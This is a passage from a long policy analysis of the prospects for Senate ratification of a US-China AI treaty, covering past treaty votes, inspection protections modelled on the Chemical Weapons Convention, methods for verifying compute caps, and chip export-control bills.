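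Other treaties never reached a floor vote. Groves recalls that in 2012 the Obama administration sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to testify for the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Democrats controlled the Senate, but the convention did not get even a committee vote. The Arms Trade Treaty went to the Senate in late 2016, and Trump withdrew the American signature in 2019.

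The Senate has approved no major arms control treaty since New START in December 2010. All five living Republican former secretaries of state had endorsed that treaty, yet most Republican senators voted no. The Senate has had few chances to vote since then, because presidents avoid sending treaties they expect to lose. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that no terms would work.

The closest precedent for a clash between the Senate's demands and China's is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Five months before negotiators finished it, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution that any such deal must require China, India and other developing countries to cut their emissions by specific amounts. The final text did not include that requirement, and no President submitted it to the Senate. An AI treaty would avoid part of this problem, since China would accept the same limits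 as the United States under either example treaty, but the Senate could still add a demand that China refused.

The failure to agree on a domestic AI bill is more recent. In September 2026 a small group of senators was negotiating one, with John Thune and Ted Cruz for the Republicans and Amy Klobuchar for the Democrats. The talks covered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

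*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their conference did not discuss AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September. Two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz left open the possibility of committee work between the election and the new Congress. As of 4 December, none of the major proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law.

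Pessimists argue that if senators can't find the 60 votes that a bill on American companies normally needs, they are unlikely to find 67 for a treaty that also depends on China. But the known disagreements were over how strict the rules should be and whether they should replace state laws, not over whether China could be trusted. The talks also took place before the November election changed the Senate's membership.

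Trump has repeated his position several times since the September summit. In early October he announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies but rejected calls to work with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026)). He also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, which fits with his agreeing to a channel for warnings but doesn't suggest that he would send the Senate a treaty.

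Beijing is no keener on a slowdown, although it talks more about cooperation. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that in September a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate about AI's dangers "fear-mongering", and that calls for a slowdown have come across in China as an American attempt to stay ahead. Trump says people who want a slowdown are trying to stop American progress because the United States is ahead. Each side suspects that a slowdown would help the other. Garekar (2026) concluded in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that neither significant AI safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a major incident.

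Much of this can be answered. The test ban vote is weak evidence that bargaining fails, because it came less than two weeks after the Senate agreed to hold it, which left almost no time to bargain. The disability convention came within five votes of passing. Ten years later, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment with a provision about China that Beijing could ignore. Some senators also want more than their leaders have offered. In their September letter, 17 Democrats asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026), which goes well beyond shared testing. Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined Richard Blumenthal in pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for federal testing (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

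The pessimists are probably right about the next two years, because the President opposes international rules and decides whether to send the Senate a treaty. They have much weaker evidence that no package could ever work. Nobody has tried to assemble one for AI, and nobody knows what the next President will think or what effect a serious accident would have.

### Avoiding the two-thirds vote

If no package can win 67 votes, a President can still make an executive agreement or ask Congress to pass an ordinary statute. Barack Obama's administration avoided calling its agreements treaties for this reason. In 2015, when Republicans held 54 Senate seats, Roll Call judged that the Iran nuclear deal would have had no chance as a treaty. Obama made that deal and the Paris climate agreement on his own authority. But such agreements may not outlast the President who makes them, and Trump later abandoned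 both.

A statute lasts longer because only Congress can repeal it. Congress could, for example, cap training runs in the United States for as long as the President certified that China had an equivalent cap. From January 2027 the Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes for a bill, compared with 11 to reach the 67 for a treaty. The bill would also need a majority in the House and the President's signature. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him, which is harder than winning consent to a treaty.

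Many in Congress also dislike being bypassed. In *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Molly Nixon (2026) argues that Presidents now make most of their promises to other countries without the Senate's consent and report them badly. She cites a government audit of 311 agreements and non-binding arrangements that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. She would prefer a return to the two-thirds vote because she thinks it keeps American commitments few and meaningful.

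In 1972 Congress approved Nixon's agreement on missiles by joint resolution, which takes only a majority in each house. The Senate sought to discourage that route for future arms control agreements in Condition 25 of its 1997 resolution. It declared that if an agreement calls for militarily significant cuts or limits to American forces or armaments, the Senate intends to consider it only as a treaty. That condition was also one of the agreed conditions, so both Democrats and Republicans have supported the principle.

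Condition 25 is a statement of the Senate's intent, so a later Senate could change its mind, and it does not bind the House. It does not cover a non-binding understanding, such as the one on military AI that Bessent announced in November, because that creates no legal obligation. It also would not cover the testing agreement if that agreement applied only to commercial models. The compute-limit agreement is a closer case because, although chips are not armaments in the ordinary sense, a cap that stopped the armed forces from training large models could well limit those forces in a militarily significant way. A President who made such an agreement without a treaty would give opponents an easy argument, and might annoy senators whose votes he needed for funding and for laws to enforce the cap.

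### The facts in dispute

The three views disagree partly about values, such as how much sovereignty matters. They also depend on different answers to some factual questions:

- Could the United States detect a serious violation early enough to respond? If it couldn't, a compute limit would fail the strict-terms test even if it could win 67 votes.
- How much would China gain by cheating, and how quickly? A small or slow gain would make imperfect verification easier to accept.
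- Would senators who demand strict verification vote yes once they had it? A bargain depends on enough of them doing so.
- Would Beijing accept any condition that required it to act before the treaty took effect? If it would, the no-package view loses much of its force.
- Did earlier treaties fail because of their terms, or because Republicans did not want to give a Democratic President a success? If it was the latter, better terms would win few votes for a Democrat, but a Republican President might need few concessions.
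- Would a serious AI accident change many votes in the Senate, and would it change minds in Beijing at the same time?

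## Protecting companies' models from inspectors

A senator who liked the idea of an AI treaty might still refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers, for fear they would leave with model weights, training code or customers' private files. The testing agreement mostly avoids this problem because each country tests at home, but the compute-limit agreement requires somebody to check what the chips are doing.

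Researchers have designed ways to confirm facts about a training run without showing inspectors the model. Parts of these designs worked in tests in 2026, but only on one chip at a time, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system in a working data center. A President who submitted a treaty with a compute limit today would have to ask senators to rely on equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

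### What the Senate demanded for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention raised a similar fear in 1997, because it lets international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into private factories. The U.S. Senate (1997) responded to that fear in its resolution of ratification.

Condition 16 applies when an OPCW employee deliberately discloses an American company's confidential business information and the company loses money. The President must tell Congress within 30 days, and then has 270 days to certify that the head of the OPCW has waived the employee's immunity from legal action. Otherwise the United States withholds half of its annual dues until the President can certify either that the immunity has been waived or that the injured company is satisfied.

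This would be weak protection for an AI company. Condition 22 capped the dues at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so the penalty started at no more than $12.5 million. A leading AI model costs many times that to train. Condition 16 also requires evidence of a leak and of a financial loss, but a Chinese laboratory could study a stolen model for years without the owner finding out. Senators would probably copy the condition anyway, because it does little harm to a treaty and gives them something to tell worried companies. They would also want measures to prevent leaks.

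Condition 18, which comes closer to that, required the President to certify, before deposit, that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. In a data center, the sample might be a checkpoint, a log of network traffic or a recording of a chip's power use. A matching AI condition would keep such samples in the country. Verification could still work if both governments trusted a facility on American soil to do the analysis. But if the condition also covered the results, it would be a killer condition, because inspectors must at least be able to tell Beijing whether a site passed.

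Under Condition 28, if the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The rule for routine inspections would make little difference to an AI treaty, since American courts already require warrants for many workplace inspections when the owner objects. The rule for challenge inspections could matter much more, because China's suspicions might rest on intelligence that it would never show to an American judge.

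Warrants also suit single visits better than the permanent presence that the compute-limit agreement calls for. Congress could reduce this problem by making consent to inspection a requirement for operating a large cluster.

Clinton certified both conditions the day after the Senate voted, in a message to Congress that the Acronym Institute (1997) reprinted. A President could promise warrants for AI inspections just as quickly. Keeping all the analysis in the United States would take longer, because someone would first have to build a facility for it.

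The Senate struck Condition 31, which would have required the President to reject all inspectors from two groups of countries. According to the original text in the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997), these were countries on the American list of supporters of terrorism and countries that the President had found to have violated American nonproliferation law in the previous five years.

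Supporters of the convention argued in the Congressional Record (1997) that other countries would retaliate by rejecting American inspectors. The United States could already refuse individual inspectors each year, and the condition did nothing about known spies from countries not on the list. Supporters had drafted a milder substitute requiring the President to give the intelligence committees every approved inspector's nationality and any damaging information about them. The rules of the debate did not allow a vote on it.

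The motion to strike Condition 31 passed by 56 votes to 44, according to the U.S. Senate's list of roll calls. It was the closest of the five votes on disputed conditions; the other four passed with at least 66 votes. A ban on Chinese inspectors would probably be at least as popular now. But it would make the two-country version of the compute-limit agreement unworkable, because that version requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve training runs together. In a treaty with more members, inspectors from other countries could replace the Chinese ones. The milder substitute from 1997 would work in either case.

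Condition 9 attracted less argument but could do great damage if senators copied it carelessly into their resolution on an AI treaty. It requires the President to certify, before depositing the instrument of ratification and every January afterwards, that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. Few companies had any commercial use for those chemicals. If an AI treaty stopped American companies from training models as large as the ones they already sell, it would significantly harm their business, and no President could honestly certify otherwise.

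Other conditions would be easy to reuse. Condition 3 requires yearly audits of how the OPCW stores confidential information. In Condition 21, the Senate supported letting a Defense Department agency help consenting companies prepare for inspections.

### Managed access and the national security exclusion

Managed access is the chemical convention's main protection for trade secrets. The law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro (1997) explained the rules to its clients in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Potential Effects on U.S. Industry*. During a challenge inspection, a company can negotiate to cover sensitive equipment, restrict sampling and keep particular inspectors out of particular areas. In return, the inspected side must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

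Similar protections apply to routine visits. A government representative may accompany the inspectors and object to their questions, and the company may keep copies of everything they collect. The firm also warned that a company's secrets could leak through the US government, because its agencies would hold the declarations and people could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

This works for chemical plants because the company's secrets are usually different from what inspectors are looking for. A company can conceal a valuable recipe while inspectors test a pipe for traces of nerve agent. In a data center the two overlap, because the best evidence of how a company trained a model is the code, the data and the weights.

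Advance notice would also be a bigger problem at data centers than at chemical plants. Chemical plants get 24 to 120 hours' notice of a routine inspection, depending on the chemicals they handle, and 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection. Chemicals can leave traces that survive a hurried clean-up, but a data center operator could stop an illegal training run and delete its records within minutes. Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator could not alter.

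The United States has a blunter form of protection from nuclear inspections. In 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which gave the agency's inspectors wider access to American nuclear sites and information. Under the protocol's national security exclusion, the United States may refuse access to activities of "direct national security significance", and to the places and information associated with them. It decides for itself when the exclusion applies. When the Senate consented to the protocol in 2004, it required the President to certify that regulations on the exclusion would be in force within 180 days after the United States deposited its instrument of ratification. The protocol did not take effect until 2009.

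Senators would probably want the same exclusion for military and intelligence data centers. That exclusion did little harm in the nuclear case because the United States already had nuclear weapons and was allowed to keep them, so nobody expected the IAEA to stop it from making them. But an AI treaty would have to restrain both governments. With a similar exclusion, either government could exempt a data center by calling it military, and the other would worry most about military sites.

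Negotiators could instead let each country keep a fixed number of chips at secret sites. The number would have to be tiny if the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the cap. At that rate, 1,000 would take about 11 days.

### How to check a training run without seeing the model

For managed access to work on AI, inspectors need a way to check secret data without seeing it. Most designs use hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct a file as large and unpredictable as a model from its hash. A company can therefore give inspectors the hash of a checkpoint today and prove later that it has not altered the checkpoint.

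Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe methods that could be combined roughly as follows:

1. The company saves its training code, data and regular checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of them.
2. Sensors that the company cannot alter record how hard the chips are working.
3. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the training run at random.
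4. The company brings the files for those stretches to a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have secured. The computers check that the files match the hashes.
5. The trusted cluster repeats each stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. The inspectors learn only whether each stretch passed.
7. They add up the computation in all the declared work and compare the total with what the sensors recorded. A large gap suggests hidden work.

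The inspecting country supplies and guards the trusted cluster's chips so that it can believe the results. To protect the models, the inspected country controls the outer room and searches people as they leave, and it may surround the room with metal to block radio signals. The cluster doesn't have to be abroad, so it fits an AI version of Condition 18.

Step 5 is difficult because repeating the same training can give slightly different numbers due to rounding, even when the company is honest, so the check has to allow some error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that replays one block of a model's layers over a few training steps inside secure hardware. It fails the block if a hash does not match or if the numbers differ by more than a set tolerance. A dishonest company might exploit that tolerance, and Baker and colleagues warn that it might fake records of training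 that never took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of this kind as still needing research and development.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid some of the repeated computation, but they can reveal other information about a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks that an answer came from a particular model by following a random path through the network. A cryptographic commitment hides the weights but not how the network's parts are connected, which a company might also consider valuable.

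A company could also try to leave work out of its declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all traffic into and out of a data center would pass. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who can later demand that the company produce the matching data in a secure facility. If a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch it about 96 percent of the time.

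The company can watch everything the gateway sends out by using an optical splitter, which copies the light in the cable. Neither the company nor the inspectors have to trust the other side's equipment.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from getting out, but it cannot stop the run itself. An operator could still smuggle data past it by hiding the data in the slight variations between an AI model's answers from run to run. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 chips could in the worst case smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. They suggest ways to prevent this, such as making the answers exactly repeatable. Nobody has built the gateway in hardware, though they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

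### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, and using them together would guard against the failure of any one. The table summarises how each layer would affect a company with secrets to protect.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and model on each chip | Little if the security holds, potentially everything if it fails | Some features exist, but skilled attackers could probably break them |
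| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Weights and training data, unless a sealed device does the analysis | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electric current, heat, electromagnetic signals | Clues to the model's design, and possibly users' text | Tests on single chips succeeded in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about violations | Anything an employee reveals beyond the agreed subject | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
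| Interviews with staff | Employees' answers to agreed questions | Secrets that slip out in conversation | Could start soon, with the same doubt |
| National intelligence | Whatever spy agencies can collect | No agreed limit | Already exists |

Chips with built-in security features would give inspectors the clearest view, but these features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's in 2024. Governments also have reason to distrust chips from a rival's supply chain. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion if the chips could not be made secure.

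The layers of verification that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a company that cheated on a large model would have to trust many people to keep quiet. This check will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Inspectors could limit leaks of company secrets by asking only a short list of agreed questions.

Sensors have the most encouraging recent results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. From five-second recordings, their software identified whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were new to it.

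They then tried four ways of disguising training. The software detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it hadn't been trained on examples of that disguise. The hardest to detect mixed small updates to a model with ordinary use, and the software detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

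Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip, recording what permitted work looked like and setting an alarm for anything else. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It went off by mistake once in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held across 20,000 chips, inspectors would get about 55,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore most of them by looking for many chips behaving suspiciously at the same time, since a large training run uses many chips, but nobody has tested this method.

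Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the alarm will then treat training as permitted work. Adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 used to set the alarm's threshold made the alarm miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A managed-access condition that kept inspectors away from the chips during this first recording could therefore ruin later checks.

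Power readings can themselves reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. They found that the software worked almost as well after they discarded all but one in every 256 measurements. A treaty might therefore protect secrets by requiring slow sensors that record less detail, but this protection is untested.

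A larger problem is that the compute-limit agreement sets its cap very low. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. By the estimate above, 2,000 H100s running for two months would exceed the cap about tenfold, so a violation could be much smaller than anything the layers are meant to catch.

### One inspection, with and without the conditions

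Suppose a company in Texas has 20,000 H100s. It declares that most of them serve customers and that it wants to train one new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap but needs approval. The inspectors worry that it will secretly train a second model above the cap. Using every chip, the company could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours. It could also spread the work over a month and use about 2 percent of the data center's capacity.

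Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would see almost everything. They would review the code and data and have cameras that the company could not tamper with, and the treaty's technical body could have someone repeat parts of the declared work. This would make it difficult to hide a second model, but a Chinese official would have read the company's training code.

Suppose the Senate adds conditions based on those of 1997. They would bar weights, code, customer data and sensor recordings from leaving the United States. They would also bar foreign inspectors from reading any of this material directly, and would require a warrant if the company refuses entry. The table shows how these conditions would probably affect each check.

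| Check | With the likely conditions | Could it work today? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and serial numbers | Survives | Yes |
| Cameras | Survive if they avoid screens and the footage stays in the country | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Survive with agreed questions | Yes, but with uncertain value |
| Power sensors | Survive if the analysis takes place in the United States | Only on single chips so far |
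| Repeating parts of the training run | Survives only in a trusted cluster on American soil | No |
| Reading code to confirm that it uses approved techniques | Fails, unless a sealed computer can do it | No |
| Giving the technical body checkpoints | Fails, but a trusted cluster could test the model instead | Only in limited trials |
| Surprise search of an undeclared room | Survives, but a warrant could delay it | Yes |

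With today's methods, the inspectors could confirm the company's declared chip count and watch for obvious changes in how it used the chips. They could not confirm how much computation the approved run took or rule out a small hidden run. A warrant that took a day to obtain would arrive after a 13-hour training run had finished. If the Senate also barred Chinese nationals, the written approval could not happen.

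The conditions could even hurt the company they are meant to protect. Article VII of the draft requires chips to be powered off if the technical body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance about their use, so a condition that keeps inspectors away from the code might force the company's data center to shut down.

A higher cap would make verification much easier. At 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher, the company would need all 20,000 chips for about eight weeks to break the limit. It could hardly hide that from a power meter while still serving its customers. Negotiators could also drop the list of approved techniques, which is the hardest rule to check without reading the code. These changes would make the treaty restrain AI development less, so its supporters would have to decide how much restraint to give up to make it verifiable.

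### What companies have accepted so far

AI companies have accepted some outside testing, but on terms far short of a foreign inspection. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give an American government institute access to major new models before and after release. Testers can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions, without having a copy of its weights.

Baker and colleagues describe a trial closer to what a treaty would need. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests. The method combines both parties' secret information in a protected part of a computer, so the company does not see the test questions and the tester does not see the model. Chip designers including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced hardware for this kind of computing. But both sides in the trial wanted it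 to work, so it is weak evidence of how the method would hold up against a government determined to cheat or steal.

No leading AI company appears to have published terms on which it would admit inspectors from a rival country. Companies that want AI development to slow could make a treaty more likely by publishing such terms. The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it had helped shape the inspection rules.

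### A demonstration that could settle the question

Before negotiators finished the chemical convention, governments held trial inspections at working plants. A similar trial for AI would need a commercial data center with at least 1,000 chips and several months of realistic work. One team would try to train a model above the cap without the inspectors noticing. Another would play dishonest inspectors and try to steal a model that the organisers had planted. Everyone would follow the conditions that the Senate is likely to impose.

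The trial should measure how many hidden runs the inspectors caught, how many false alarms they had to investigate, and how much the thieves learned about the planted model. The organisers would have to repeat it on Chinese chips, because both 2026 sensor tests used Nvidia's. If the inspectors caught nearly every hidden run and the thieves learned nothing useful, it would be hard to argue that inspection must expose American models. Even senators who wanted a compute limit would have good reason to vote against enforcing it this way if the thieves succeeded.

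The United States could begin without China, perhaps with Britain acting as the inspecting country, and brief the Senate's Intelligence Committee on the results. The first step could be a basic test of the design by Cankaya and colleagues, who think one server running a model, one gateway and one server for checking would be enough.

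## Keeping export controls on chips

Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell certain advanced AI chips to China. The President could offer to ease these export controls in treaty negotiations, and the offer would be valuable because only a few companies in the world can make such chips. A senator satisfied with the inspection rules might still fear that the President had promised China easier access to chips in return for its signature.

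In 1997 the Senate dealt with a similar fear by making President Clinton guarantee that the Chemical Weapons Convention would not weaken American export controls. Senators would very probably demand the same guarantee for an AI treaty. The testing agreement could still succeed with that guarantee, but the compute-limit agreement might fail because China would be giving up far more and would expect more in return.

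### What the Senate required in 1997

Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention worried that a country such as Iran might cite two of its articles to demand equipment that the United States and its allies refused to sell. Article X promises members help in defending themselves against chemical attack, and Article XI discourages restrictions on trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. The allies coordinated their refusals through the Australia Group, an informal forum whose members harmonise their export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons.

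The U.S. Senate protected these controls in Condition 7, one of the 28 that both sides accepted. The President had to do four things:

1. Certify before deposit that nothing in the convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls, and that every member could still impose controls for reasons of foreign policy or national security.
2. Certify before deposit that every member of the Australia Group had officially given two assurances. Each had to agree that the group's controls were compatible with the convention, and to commit itself to keeping them against countries outside the group. The assurances had to come from senior officials who could speak for their governments, and an ambassador in Washington did not count.
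3. Certify every year that the members' controls were at least as effective as on the day the United States ratified, and that the group still worked.
4. Consult the Senate, if the yearly certification became impossible, about a resolution supporting continued membership of the convention.

The President also had to block any attempt within the group to endorse the view that the convention required members to drop their controls. The Senate declared that the group's collapse would be a "fundamental change in circumstances", which can justify withdrawal under treaty law. But if the President could not certify, Condition 7 required only consultation, not withdrawal.

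American diplomats presumably collected the assurances in advance, since the group had about 30 members and Clinton certified the day after the vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) labels the condition "Helms #11", which suggests that it came from Jesse Helms's list of demands. Helms voted against the convention even though the Senate had adopted the condition.

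Condition 32, one of the five that supporters regarded as killer conditions, would have barred the United States from joining the convention until its members rewrote the articles on sharing technology. More than 160 countries had signed the existing text, and some of them valued those articles. At least 66 senators voted to strike the condition. It would have required agreement from the countries the controls were aimed at, whereas Condition 7 required agreement only from friendly governments that already had the controls.

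### The same clauses written for chips

An AI version of Condition 7 might say:

> Before depositing the instrument of ratification, the President shall certify that nothing in this treaty requires the United States to loosen its export controls on AI chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology, and that each allied country that makes such equipment has agreed to keep its own controls on sales to China. Every year afterwards, the President shall certify that all these controls are at least as effective as on the day of ratification. If the President cannot certify this, the President shall consult the Senate about a resolution supporting continued membership.

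An AI version of Condition 32 might say:

> The President shall not deposit the instrument of ratification until the United States and China have removed from the treaty every article that promises either country access to chips, AI technology or technical help.

The first sentence of the Condition 7 version would be easy to satisfy if negotiators kept export controls out of the treaty. That sentence states how the United States reads the text and would require nothing of China. It would also leave the President free to approve more chip sales to China by licence, as a favour outside the treaty.

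The yearly certification would close that gap, because a President who approved many more sales could not honestly say that the controls were as effective as before. It would also be harder to apply to chips than to chemicals, because nerve agents change slowly, while a leading AI chip is out of date within a few years. Suppose the controls banned the best chip of 2029, but by 2032 allowed its sale and banned only its successor. Senators who wanted to keep China a fixed number of years behind might accept that as equally effective, but those who wanted to deny China a fixed level of computing power would not. The resolution would need to specify which of these goals to use in judging effectiveness.

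The allied assurances could cause more trouble than they did in 1997, because there is no equivalent of the Australia Group for chips. The closest is the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, which decides by consensus and includes Russia. Control of chipmaking equipment depends mainly on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the Dutch government is now in open dispute with Congress over who decides what Dutch companies may sell. Under this condition, any of these allies could hold up an American treaty with China by withholding its assurance.

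The Condition 32 version would do no harm if the treaty contained no promise of technology. If China had insisted on such a promise, the condition would reopen the whole bargain. Careless wording could also block inspections. American inspectors would have to bring advanced American chips into China to set up a trusted cluster there, and export controls may forbid that. Either version would need an exception for verification equipment.

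### Three bills in the defence package

The best evidence of what senators want is a set of bills that Congress is adding to the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

| Bill | Leading sponsors in the Senate | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (R), with backing from both parties | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, and reports from exporters when chips go astray |
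| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (R), Jim Risch (R), Chuck Schumer (D), Andy Kim (D) | Give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, then apply American controls to the companies of those that have not |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (R) | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |

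In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of Cotton's bill by 42 votes to 0. In July Banks got his bill into the Senate's defence package (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By September Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Cotton's bill, and Ricketts's bill was also in the package (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

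Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, agreeing to all three. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

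Scott approved the bills shortly before he opened a hearing on chip smuggling with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. He told anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills. She also wants to rein in AI development at home, which shows that a senator can favour limits on American companies and still oppose selling chips to China.

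Democrats have already objected to trading the controls away. During Xi's visit in September, Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", and Warren said that Congress should set the rules by law instead of leaving them to talks with China. Both were attacking a President of the other party, but a Democratic President who offered Beijing chips in exchange for a treaty could expect Republicans to repeat these objections, and some Democrats would find it awkward to disagree.

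The bills are only indirect evidence about a treaty. Senators will vote on the whole defence package, so a yes vote will show little about any one senator's view of chip controls. The 42–0 vote was on chips alone, but it was in the House, which has no vote on treaties. It also concerned tracking, which is easier to support than a ban on sales.

A scandal has probably also added to the support. Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has since returned to his job and says he never gave her sensitive information. After the resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). But the committee vote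 and the agreement to include Cotton's bill came earlier, so the scandal cannot be the main reason for the support.

### Who objects

The technology industry lobbied against the bills. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a September letter urging Congress to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence package. The council argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would make foreign buyers distrust it. Roll Call described Anthropic as a notable exception among the major AI companies.

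In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes the company's continuing campaign for sales to China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's main argument is that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) explains. He has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but it matters for a treaty because inspectors would find it harder to count Chinese chips than chips from an American company that keeps sales records.

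The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act because it could apply American rules to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on chips. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

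China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. JPMorgan estimates that the controls proposed in the MATCH Act could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Negotiators in Congress have softened the bill a little, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them.

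The Chinese government has also objected, saying in a statement quoted by Roll Call that these and similar measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". China could be expected to object, and the statement gives little indication of what it would offer to have the controls lifted.

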